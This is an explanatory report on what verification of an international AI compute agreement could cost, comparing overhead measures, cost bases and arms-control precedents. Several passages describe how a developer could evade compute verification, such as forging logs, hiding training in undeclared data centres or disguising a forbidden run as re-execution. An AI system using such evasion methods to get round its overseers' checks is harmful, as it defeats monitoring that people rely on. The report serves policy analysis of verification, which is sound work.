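# How much verification could an international AI agreement afford, and who would pay?

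## What is a verification budget, and what is it a share of?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would limit how states build or use the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. Verification means checking that each side keeps to the limits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, defines it as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". Many proposals start from computing power, or compute, because training frontier models requires large data centres full of specialised chips, and chips are easier to find and count than data or algorithms. Verification also requires chips, money, staff and time. A verification budget is the total of these, expressed as a share of the cost of the activity being checked. No agreement has set a verification budget so far.

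Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up a training run. The cap is invented but realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer in state A spends three months training a model and reports using 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. State B has no reason to believe the report. It could ask for the developer's logs, but the developer could forge them. It could ask to send its own engineers into the data centre, but they could then copy the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the finished model), and A will not hand those to a rival. Much of the cost of verification comes from having to check reports like this one without direct access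 to the developer's systems.

### The vocabulary of checking

A's developer and the state responsible for it are together the *prover*, the party whose computing is being checked. B is the *verifier*, though an international body or an auditor could take that role. Under a mutual agreement, each state is the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's.

The *claim* is the exact statement to be verified, such as "The run that produced this model used no more than 10²⁷ FLOP." "Our AI programme is safe" doesn't qualify, because no agreed procedure would settle it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They ask how a state could show that it follows a technical rule, and leave to a separate analysis whether the rule makes anyone safer.

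A *commitment* is a cryptographic fingerprint of some data, such as the weights at a given hour of training. The prover publishes the fingerprint and keeps the data. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, and changing even one weight would give a different fingerprint, so the prover cannot later substitute a different training history unnoticed. A commitment alone is not evidence of how the weights were produced, but it gives other methods a fixed record to check.

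One of those methods is the *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. A's developer could prove that the declared training procedure, applied to the weights behind Monday's commitment, produces the weights behind Tuesday's. B could check the proof without seeing either set of weights, and would not need to trust A's chips or staff. Producing the proof, however, takes far more computing than the training step it covers.

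*Re-execution*, also called replay or recomputation, is cruder. A verifier loads Monday's weights and data, runs the declared work again, and checks whether the result matches Tuesday's weights. This takes about as much computation as the original work did. Whoever does it also holds the weights, so Baker and colleagues propose using small trusted clusters that both sides can physically secure. The work also has to be repeatable. Chips that add many numbers in parallel can round them differently from one run to the next, so the verifier has to tell an innocent discrepancy from a false declaration.

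With *hardware attestation*, the chip signs a statement about the code it is running. This is cheap, but only as trustworthy as the chip and its maker. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip methods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects some state-level attackers to defeat confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run agreed code on data that each keeps private.

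All of these methods test work that the prover has declared, so none of them rules out a second training run in another building. *Completeness* means that no computation was left undeclared, and Baker and colleagues split verifying it into two tasks: accounting for all the use of known data centres, and establishing that no hidden ones exist. To check for undeclared computation, the verifier needs other tools, and Baker and colleagues discuss power meters, taps on the cables between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. Several of these use hardly any compute, but they cost money, so they belong in the budget.

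### Three quantities that all go by the name of overhead

An engineer who puts a scheme's overhead at 2% and a cryptographer who puts it at a thousandfold may both be right, because they are measuring different things.

The *running overhead*, d, is the extra cost the prover pays on all of the work so that someone can check it later. It covers running the chips repeatably, computing fingerprints and storing intermediate weights. If a training run costs $500 million and these steps slow it by 2%, then d is 2%, or $10 million. The prover pays this even if the verifier never checks anything.

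The *proving multiple*, r, is the cost of proving a piece of computation divided by the cost of doing it once. Suppose, for illustration, that r is 1,000 (measured values come later in the report). Proving a stretch of training that cost $25,000 would then cost $25 million, and proving the entire $500 million run would cost $500 billion. That is nearly as much as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed to spend on compute and infrastructure over the coming years. The commitment is between $542 billion and $567 billion, according to the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

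The prover would prove only a *sampled share* of the run, s, so the scheme's cost depends on the product of s and r. The $25,000 stretch is one part in 20,000 of the run, so s is 0.005% and s × r is 5%. Re-execution has an r near 1, so it reaches the same 5% by covering a twentieth of the run. A later section discusses how much confidence each sample gives.

Then there are fixed costs, F, which do not grow with the amount of computing: inspectors, sensors, a trusted cluster, the engineering of the scheme itself. Say $15 million, or 3% of the run. The total budget is

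B = d + s × r + F

with every term expressed as a share of the same activity over the same period. Here that gives 2% + 5% + 3% = 10%, or $50 million.

The fixed term, the cost of development, is the hardest to estimate. For hardware that could verify claims between states, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility". If the optimistic estimate is right, the development cost per run soon becomes small because it is spread over every run the agreement covers, but if the most pessimistic one is right, this method could not be developed at any budget.

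### The same fifty million dollars against different bases

The 10% above is a share of the cost of one training run. Other denominators are just as defensible and give very different percentages.

*The final training run* produces the released model, and its cost is what most people mean by the cost of a frontier model. The newest model for which Epoch AI gives a detailed figure is again Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. Epoch's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, and at that rate a leading run in mid-2026 would have cost about $1.7 billion. This extrapolation may be too high. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that in July 2026 the most expensive run in Epoch's database still cost hundreds of millions of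 dollars, though the database has costs for only some models and could be missing a more expensive run. A billion-dollar run in 2026 would be consistent with *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which expected the largest models to pass that mark by 2027.

*Research compute* is all the compute a developer uses to make models, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, with final training runs making up 9.6% of that. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that had just published their accounts.

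Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on *inference*, which means running finished models for users. It calls the estimate somewhat speculative. Anthropic's spending has since grown sharply, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

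*Capital spending* is the money spent on building data centres and filling them with chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the hyperscalers, the few companies that own most of the world's large data centres, were expected to have nearly $700 billion in capital spending in 2026. By May, Epoch AI was describing AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year.

| Base | Size | $50 million as a share | Figure from |
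| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training Grok 4 | $490 million | 10.2% | Epoch AI |
| A leading run in mid-2026, by extrapolation | $1.7 billion | 2.9% | arithmetic on Epoch's trend |
| Anthropic's inference, 2025 | $2.7 billion | 1.9% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's research compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 1.2% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 1.0% | Denain and Wu |
| Building a one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | 0.13% | Epoch AI |
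| Anthropic's compute of all kinds, yearly rate in late 2026 | $40 billion | 0.13% | Epoch AI |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2026 | $700 billion | 0.007% | Axios |

The sum of money is the same in every row, but the share it represents falls by a factor of about 1,400 from the top row to the bottom. A promise to spend "1% on verification" could therefore mean $4.9 million or $7 billion, depending on which total the 1% is taken from. The larger sum would pay for fourteen training runs the size of Grok 4's.

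The bases also overlap. Cloud companies recover capital spending through the rent that developers pay for research and inference, so adding the rows together would count some money twice. Axios notes that part of capital spending pays for future capacity and the upkeep of existing systems, rather than chips for this year's work. Expressing the cost of checking one training run as a share of capital spending is close to meaningless, although capital spending gives some indication of what the industry as a whole could afford.

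The share would be much larger for a small developer. In the year that Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute, including roughly $32 million on final runs. Fifty million dollars would have been 35% of its research compute spending and more than it spent on final runs. A scheme with high fixed costs could therefore ruin smaller developers while barely affecting the companies that worry negotiators most.

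The right base depends on the claim being verified. The cap in the example applies to single training runs, which suggests the final run as the base. But B also wants to know that A's developer has not hidden a forbidden run among its experiments or inference, so B needs checkable records of those too, and the running overhead then applies to everything in the data centre. For a developer with OpenAI's proportions in 2024, roughly $500 million of final runs within $5 billion of research compute, a 2% running overhead on all the research comes to $100 million, or 20% of the cost of the final runs. The budget in the earlier example would rise from 10% to 28% of the final-run cost with no change in the technology, even before including the overhead of recording inference. When the terms of the formula apply to different amounts of work, it is safer to convert each to dollars before dividing.

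### How accounting rules shift the base

Even the term "final training run" is imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI excludes derisking runs, the experiments developers use to prepare for a big run. Counting them would enlarge the base. For MiniMax, one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of Denain and Wu's estimate of 2025 training spending. Without the Hailuo family, the share of final runs drops from 22.6% to 12.2%.

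The dollar cost of a given number of operations is also uncertain. To estimate it, Denain and Wu divide the FLOP count by the speed a chip actually achieves and multiply the resulting hours by a rental price. For the main phase of training, they assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then cost between $120 million and $560 million, and $50 million of verification would be between 42% and 9% of that cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the paper behind the forecast by Cottier and colleagues, sets out three ways of costing a model. One spreads the purchase price of the hardware over the final run, whereas earlier estimates used cloud rental prices. An agreement that caps operations but budgets in dollars would need a single costing method, applied consistently.

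*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of what to count. It addresses laws that apply above a threshold of cost or compute, which give developers a reason to make their totals look small. Its main principle is to count everything a project spends on developing a model, including discarded branches, data preparation and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from. The paper's cautionary example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. According to the paper, that figure left out the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, which contributed much to V3's capabilities. Measured against the reported figure, $50 million of verification would look like an overhead of more than 800%.

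A percentage budget would give provers the same motive to define the base narrowly, since a developer obliged to spend a fixed share on verification would pay less. Even if the agreement sets a fixed sum, a narrow base makes the burden look heavier and helps the developer argue for relief. Advocates of strict verification have the opposite temptation, to divide the cost by capital spending so that it looks negligible.

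Casper and colleagues allow two exemptions. Developers need not count what others spent on openly available models and data. They suggest an exception for resources the developer itself released within about six months before the project began, because otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and continue developing it without counting its earlier spending. Developers may also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it does not make the model more capable.

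The remaining principles concern procedure. Developers may estimate where exact figures are out of reach, but they must file an itemised report that an auditor can examine. Cost and compute get separate thresholds because a developer can trade one against the other, for example by replacing expensive human-written text with machine-generated text, which is cheap but needs a great deal of computing. Regulators should revise the standards often, perhaps every quarter or half-year. This matters for a verification budget because a developer's compute spending can change quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Over that year, a verification bill fixed at $50 million per half-year would have fallen from 2.1% of the company's compute spending to 0.6%.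 A bill fixed at 2.1% would have grown to about $190 million, whether or not there was more to check.

Casper and colleagues did not consider how the exemption for risk reduction should treat verification work. If proofs and re-execution counted toward A's cap, submitting to verification would reduce how much A could train. The natural reading of the exemption leaves verification out of the count. But re-executing a training run involves the same operations as training, so a prover could label a forbidden run as a check on a permitted one. Casper and colleagues criticise existing industry guidelines for leaving recomputation out of the total, because developers could use the gap to hide part of their work. A workable rule would probably exempt verification from the cap but require the prover to declare it, and would count its full cost in the budget.

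## What overhead do AI developers already accept, and what ceilings have been proposed?

The ceilings described here are researchers' judgements, and none comes from a developer or a government. Companies have published the overhead of some things they already do, such as running their chips reproducibly and screening their models' outputs. Those figures come from working systems, but the companies accepted the overhead for their own benefit.

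### Ceilings that researchers have proposed

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) sets a limit for any method of verifying training: "Single-digit-percent overhead, not factor-of-two." They argue that the overhead must be low enough for a developer to rationally accept at the price of frontier training. On Grok 4's $490 million run, 9% overhead would add $44 million, while a factor of two would add another $490 million. A 9% slowdown would add about eight days to a three-month run, and a factor of two would add three months unless the developer could get twice as many chips.

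The limit applies only to the running overhead d, which the developer pays during training, and excludes the cost of producing the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their own design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run, mostly for reproducible execution and the rest for cryptographic fingerprints. The limit is therefore almost exactly the most they expect their method to need. It may still be right, but it is hard to tell how far it reflects what a developer would tolerate and how far it reflects what the researchers think they can deliver. It also leaves little margin. The fingerprinting software they tested added up to 3.3%, compared with the 1.5% at most that they expect from an optimised version, and using the tested software would bring the worst-case total to about 11.5%.

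A method could also meet the ceiling for one declared run but far exceed it across a whole developer, if the verifier needs reproducible records of the experiments too. If a developer divided its research compute between experiments and final runs as OpenAI did in 2024, a 5% running overhead on all of that compute would cost half as much as the final runs.

Smaller percentages have come up in public discussion of Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that includes checks on whether data centres are only running finished models or also training new ones. Informal calculations in that discussion used allowances of 0.1% of a data centre's compute for zero-knowledge proofs, or 1% for re-execution. These are assumptions chosen to show that a small allowance could support a lot of verification if the verifier checks a random sample, and they aren't based on what an operator would accept.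 They also apply to a much larger base. One per cent of a $38 billion data centre is $380 million, more than eight times the $44 million that 9% of Grok 4's training run would cost, though the $380 million buys capacity for several years.

Plan A also shows that high overhead on training is sometimes desirable. If an agreement lets a data centre run models but not train them, the checks are meant to slow training, and only the slowdown of permitted work is a drawback. Plan A aims to make illicit training a thousand times slower while slowing ordinary use far less. A single-digit ceiling on training overhead therefore makes sense only where the agreement permits the training.

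Other proposals treat low overhead as a goal without tying it to a percentage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes randomly sampling records that the prover has already committed to, which is meant to keep overhead low. In their summary, Baker and colleagues compare the strengths and weaknesses of six layers of verification but set no maximum cost. They limit the scope to computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller projects would bear none of the cost.

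In the executive summary of *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) treat the ceiling as a question for negotiators. They ask how much certainty each state needs, and how much expense, loss of security, delay or slowing of AI computations it would accept for a little more. The summary gives no figure. If they are right to ask about small gains in certainty, a fixed percentage is the wrong kind of ceiling. A state might accept a 3% slowdown that raises its chance of catching a violation from 50% to 90%, then refuse another 3% that raises it from 90% to 92%. It might also accept a slower data centre more readily than a cheaper method that exposes its model weights.

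### What reproducible execution costs in production

Reproducible execution has the best evidence of any part of the running overhead, because several developers already accept it. It is needed because rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. A chip that stores numbers in 32 bits and adds 1 to 100,000,000 gets 100,000,000, since it has too few digits to record the difference. If it then subtracts 100,000,000, the result is 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. On ordinary software, the order of addition can depend on which processor finishes first.

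A finished model can also produce slightly different numbers for the same request, depending on what other requests the server is handling. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software may divide up the arithmetic differently for a large batch than for a small one. Software is *batch-invariant* if each piece of text gets bit-for-bit the same result whatever else is in the batch.

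Developers have reasons unrelated to treaties to want separate programs to compute exactly the same results. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, the answers are scored, and the model's weights are adjusted to reflect the scores. One program usually generates the answers while another adjusts the weights. If the two calculate different probabilities for the same answer, the second is adjusting a slightly different model from the one that wrote it. Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, makes the two agree exactly, and says in *Interaction Models* that this helps with training stability and debugging. It reports that doing so reduces end-to-end performance by less than 5%. For a time its batch-invariant software was faster than the ordinary kind, because the company had also rewritten how the chips exchange data. This is well beyond a laboratory demonstration, since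 the model has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time.

The overhead was much higher a year or so earlier. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a performance overhead of 34.35% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, and 61.5% for Thinking Machines' first release. These tests covered only the running of models, so their results are not directly comparable with the later 5%. Still, anyone who set a verification budget in September 2025 from the best public figures would have allowed several times too much for this overhead.

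*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports reproducible, batch-invariant software for training and running the company's model "with minimal performance overhead", but gives no percentage. It does show where the overhead would have come from. A common way to speed up attention, the step in which a model relates each word to earlier ones, is to split one long text across several processors, but this changes the order of addition. DeepSeek wrote one program that keeps each text on a single processor and a second that uses several processors but adds in the same order as the first, and it calls the remaining overhead negligible. In the training step that works out how to change the weights, each processor stores partial sums in its own place, and these are then combined in a fixed order. DeepSeek also gave up another standard speed-up, for matrix multiplication, in most cases, and says that other optimisations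 made up for the loss in most major scenarios.

More recent work tries to remove the remaining slowdown. Earlier batch-invariant systems used one method of multiplication for every batch, even where another would have been faster. *Detent* (2026) describes a system that can choose among several methods, but without the state of the batch influencing the choice, and reports speeds close to those of unmodified software. Another approach leaves the fast software unchanged and reproduces the conditions in which it ran. In experiments reported in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), models gave identical results on repeated runs with the same type of chip, software versions, number format and division of the model across chips. Major updates to the software libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. The developer might lose almost no speed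 with this approach, but the verifier would need matching chips and an archive of old software.

The slowdown for the largest training runs is still uncertain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% from training a model with 7 billion parameters reproducibly on eight chips. A frontier run uses many thousands of chips, and developers often split single layers of the model between them, so the chips must constantly add up one another's partial results. The same study found that the reproducible settings available for that arrangement lost 64% to 89% of the bandwidth between chips. The whole run would slow down by less, since chips also spend time calculating, but the total could still exceed the single-digit ceiling. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to fix this. Thinking Machines reports reproducible communication of this general kind on Nvidia's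 newer Blackwell chips, so the fix looks plausible, but that result doesn't show that it would work on a run many times larger. The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also does not yet cover models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, though DeepSeek has made the training of such a model reproducible.

### Safety monitoring and compute promised to safety

Companies also spend compute on checking what their models produce. OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. A model called Safety Reasoner does this work by comparing content with a written policy. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, it evaluates outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones during generation. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select content that might be relevant,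 and Safety Reasoner examines only that.

The 16% is the top of a range, so typical launches presumably use a smaller share, and in context "total compute" seems to mean the compute that serves the product, not the compute that trained it. Even so, OpenAI itself says it has accepted a double-digit overhead on a working system. If Anthropic had spent the same share of its 2025 inference spending, which Epoch AI estimates at $2.7 billion, the bill would have been about $430 million, not far below the cost of training Grok 4. This doesn't show that developers would accept 16% for verification. OpenAI's spending helps it avoid the lawsuits and lost customers that would follow if its video service produced illegal or dangerous material, and the company can cut that spending whenever it finds a cheaper filter.

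Compute promised to safety research is a closer comparison, because much of the benefit would go to people outside the company. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to Superalignment, its project on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had disbanded the team by May 2024, when Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that it had never received that share. Baker and colleagues cite Kahn's report when they write that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety.

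Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of its total, because the promise referred to a stock of compute fixed in 2023. If a developer's compute triples every year, a fifth of the original amount is about 2% of the total two years later. The broken pledge suggests that a negotiator should give little weight to a voluntary percentage unless someone outside the company can count the chips. It doesn't prove that developers would refuse to pay for verification, particularly under a treaty with penalties.

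### Why the private costs are weak evidence of willingness to pay

A developer that accepts a 5% slowdown to make training stable presumably considers stability worth at least that much. This doesn't show how much slowdown it would accept to reassure a rival. It might accept none, or far more than 5% if the alternative were an unrestrained race.

If a developer already trains reproducibly for its own reasons, an agreement doesn't add that expense. The remaining running overhead is mainly fingerprinting, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add 0.5% to 1.5% to the cost of a training run, or between $2.5 million and $7.4 million for a run the size of Grok 4's. Negotiators could then argue about this much smaller amount, plus the cost of the checks themselves.

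An agreement could only partly rely on this saving. A developer that uses reproducible software by choice can drop it for an experiment or when a faster method appears, whereas a treaty would require it for all covered work for as long as the treaty lasts. Developers may also need less reproducibility than a verifier would. To debug a training run, a developer has to repeat a calculation on its own machines, perhaps the same week, but a verifier may have to repeat it months later on separate hardware. The developer then has to worry about what the verifier's machines could leak.

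The private figures may understate what developers would accept under an agreement, because a company that slows itself down by 5% loses ground to competitors who don't, while a mutual agreement would slow both sides by a similar amount. Businesses that deploy AI could also become paying customers for verification. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, which hosted the *AViD Workshop 2026* for more than a hundred researchers in May, list assurance for these businesses among the uses of trustworthy evidence about models, alongside international coordination. If businesses start to pay for such evidence, developers will have a commercial reason to bear part of the cost before any treaty requires it.

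## What did earlier arms agreements spend on verification, and who paid?

States have paid to check one another's weapons programmes for decades, and many of the costs are public. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities to check whether anyone has diverted uranium or plutonium to make bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work on chemical weapons. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) later extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. The two countries also agreed to measure each other's nuclear tests. These states were paying to reassure a rival or to be reassured by one, whereas a developer that runs its chips reproducibly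 does so for its own benefit.

### Agencies that charge all their members

In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the IAEA allots €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, or 39% of its operating budget. Member states pay nearly all of this through annual contributions, and their General Conference sets each state's share. The agency expects to recover about €1.5 million in 2026 under individual safeguards (inspection) agreements, which is less than 1% of its verification spending.

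Salaries and benefits take up 74% of the agency's operating budget. *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass, 1996) reports that the agency spent about $70 million a year on safeguards in the mid-1990s, a quarter of it from the United States. In 1994 its inspectors did about 9,500 person-days of inspection, covering 170 power reactors, 158 research reactors, 196 other facilities such as enrichment plants, and 334 further locations. Dividing the whole safeguards budget by those days gives roughly $7,400 per person-day of inspection.

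Funding for the IAEA's safeguards has often lagged behind the work. Krass found that the safeguards budget had stayed flat after inflation since 1984, while the number of facilities grew by about ten a year. Inspection days fell by nearly 14% between 1990 and 1994, and the share of facilities where the agency fully met its own goals fell from 83% to 68%. Thirty years later, the agency proposed a budget for 2026 and 2027 that would have kept pace with inflation, but its members kept the budget at its 2025 level in euros, a cut of €51 million over the two years after inflation. The agency also lists €51.3 million of verification work and equipment for 2026 that its regular budget does not cover. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* accepts that safeguards will probably need more money as the amount of nuclear material grows.

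Some members also pay late. *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, and calls their increase unprecedented.

Members may be reluctant partly because of where the money goes. The IAEA cannot openly treat one state as more suspicious than another, so it concentrates on the places with the most nuclear material. Krass reports that in the mid-1990s Germany and Japan accounted for 60% of safeguards spending, and that at least 85% went on countries that posed virtually no threat. Yet Iraq had built up a secret weapons programme for more than ten years while inspectors routinely visited its declared sites and found nothing wrong. Spending more on the same inspections would not have exposed the programme, and re-executing a declared AI training run would likewise not expose a hidden data centre.

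The OPCW has one payment rule for its general costs and another for the destruction of weapons. Members pay the general costs according to the United Nations scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership, under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as cited in a draft decision by the OPCW (2025). The OPCW (2024) set these contributions at €80.0 million for 2025.

A state that owns chemical weapons has to pay for much more of its own verification. The OPCW's *Article IV* makes each state pay to destroy its weapons and says it "shall also meet the costs of verification of storage and destruction", unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise. If two states already verify the destruction of each other's weapons well enough, the council can also limit the OPCW to complementary checks, for which all members pay. A possessor therefore has a financial reason to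 arrange mutual inspections with another possessor. *Information About the Convention*, published by NACWC, the Indian authority for the convention, says that the owner also pays when the OPCW verifies the destruction of a weapons factory.

This rule raises money only while there are weapons to destroy. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023. For 2025, the OPCW expected €71,449 in reimbursements for verification, less than a thousandth of what it charged its members. An agency that relied on billing the inspected states would have lost its income when the treaty achieved its main purpose.

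The OPCW's members also argue about money. In 2021 they adopted a two-year budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions. The Trench's *26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties (CSP-26)* quotes the Director-General, Fernando Arias, as saying that a decade of inflation had made frozen budgets unworkable. The budget for 2026 and 2027 was frozen again and provided for 210 inspections of chemical industry sites in 2026, compared with 241 per year before the COVID-19 pandemic. In its statement on the *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India praised the freeze and asked for a return to 241 inspections in 2027.

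### Missile inspections, with the bill split in two

The INF treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors first visited every declared base, 133 of them Soviet and 31 American, to check the two sides' lists. Each side could then make 20 short-notice visits a year, a limit that later fell in stages to 10. Each also stationed monitors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

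According to the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990), the inspecting side usually paid its inspectors and flew them to an agreed airport, and the host paid for their meals, lodging, escorts and travel inside the country. Under the INF treaty's inspection protocol, however, the side that sent permanent monitors paid their living costs.

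START divided the costs in more detail. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the host paid to park and guard the inspectors' aircraft, while the inspecting side paid for fuel and ground services. Under the US State Department's *Annex 14 Settlement of Accounts* (2002), each side sent the other an itemised list every three months of the goods and services it had provided. If the two lists were comparable in a given category, neither side paid. If they weren't, the side that had spent more billed the other for the difference. Some prices were fixed, such as $15,000 for a flight taking monitors to or from a factory and $36,000 for a flight delivering equipment and supplies. Offsetting the two lists saved the governments a lot of small payments, but it saves less when one side has many more sites to inspect than the other.

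Both treaties turned out cheaper than officials had expected. The Congressional Budget Office's figures implied that monitoring the INF treaty would cost the United States between $641 million and $1.2 billion over 13 years. A 1992 study cited by Krass, which drew on two more years of experience, put the total at $490 million. Permanently monitoring the two factories cost the United States $12.4 million a year, rather than the predicted $30 million to $50 million. That was still about ten times the cost of a year's full quota of visits to Soviet bases, at about $60,000 per visit. Planners had expected START to put permanent monitors at four or five factories in each country, but the final treaty provided for one.

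Hosting an inspection usually cost more than carrying one out, because the host had secrets to protect. The Congressional Budget Office reports that the United States spent roughly $100 million securing communications around the Utah factory to keep Soviet monitors from collecting information unrelated to the treaty. That is between a fifth and a third of the office's estimate for all one-time costs of the INF treaty, including destroying the missiles. For later treaties, the office also allowed $100,000 to $5 million each time an inspection disrupted a factory, including compensation for lost output.

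The Soviet Union also worried about secrecy. At Votkinsk, the Americans installed an X-ray scanner to check that no banned SS-20 missile left the factory inside the casing of a permitted SS-25. The scanner had cost about $40 million to develop and build, and Soviet officials feared that its images would also reveal how the SS-25 was built. The Soviets used no such scanner in Utah, and they sent many of their inspectors on ordinary Aeroflot flights, which was cheaper but gave the Americans more warning. European governments had similar worries during talks on conventional forces in Europe, and negotiators dropped permanent factory monitoring from that treaty. It would have opened European factories to inspectors but not those in the United States and Canada, which lay outside the treaty's area.

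### A limit on nuclear tests, with a bill for each explosion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. For more than 15 years the United States and the Soviet Union kept to the limit without ratifying the treaty, and each monitored the other's tests with distant seismographs. The United States then insisted on measuring large Soviet tests on site. Its method, CORRTEX, uses a cable in a second hole drilled next to the one that holds the bomb. The explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and inspectors calculate the explosion's power from how fast the cable is crushed.

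The Congressional Budget Office expected this treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions to cost the United States $85 million to $200 million at the outset and then $50 million to $100 million a year. It assumed two to six monitored Soviet tests a year, so each would have cost roughly $17 million to $25 million, including hosting Soviet teams in Nevada. The inspecting side would pay for everything except its inspectors' lodging. *U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Treaties Have Downside* (Los Angeles Times, January 1991) pointed out that ratification had left the limit unchanged and greatly increased the cost of enforcing it.

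Krass calls the arrangement "a textbook example of verification overkill". CORRTEX had an error of about 30%, compared with 50% for distant seismographs. For a test right at the limit, CORRTEX would have given a reading between 115 and 195 kilotons, and seismographs between 100 and 225. Krass argues that the Soviet Union could not have exploited the difference, because cheating was risky when a Soviet planner could not know where in the wider range the American reading would fall. Both countries stopped testing before the system came into regular use, and the United States paid about $4 million a year to keep its inspectors on standby.

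CORRTEX could not help enforce a complete ban on testing, because it needs advance notice and a large explosion. Networks of sensors can detect unannounced tests. Krass estimates that the American network costs between $10 million and $100 million a year, and says it could detect explosions of one kiloton or less. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force, relies mainly on an international network of this kind, which its member states finance together. A network costs about the same each year however many tests take place, whereas the cost of CORRTEX rises with every large test.

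### Verification costs as a share of the activity

Nuclear safeguards have an obvious commercial activity to compare them with, which is selling electricity. A news summary by AllMind AI gives the capacity of the world's 416 operating reactors as about 376 gigawatts. Suppose that they run at 80% of capacity on average and sell their electricity for €60 per megawatt-hour. Both figures are assumptions. The calculation is then:

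376 GW × 8,760 hours × 80% ≈ 2,635 million megawatt-hours

2,635 million × €60 ≈ €158 billion

€171.4 million ÷ €158 billion ≈ 0.11%

At half the price, the share would be 0.22%. The worldwide figure is also too low for most of the countries that the IAEA inspects closely. States with recognised nuclear arsenals have many of the world's reactors but received only 8% to 10% of safeguards spending in the 1990s. If they have two-thirds of the capacity and receive a tenth of the spending, the share for other countries is about 0.3%.

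Verification costs for the missile treaties are harder to express as a percentage, because the treaties ended the activity being checked. One option is to compare the cost of monitoring with what the United States saved by giving up its missiles. The $490 million for the INF treaty averages $38 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that removing the missiles would save up to $1.1 billion a year, but government auditors found savings of only $219 million and $240 million in the first two years. The budget office made a similar comparison for the five agreements under negotiation or awaiting approval in 1990, which it expected to save $9.2 billion a year once fully in effect.

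| Verification cost | Compared with | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA verification, €171.4 million in 2026 | World sales of nuclear electricity, about €158 billion a year (assumed) | 0.11% |
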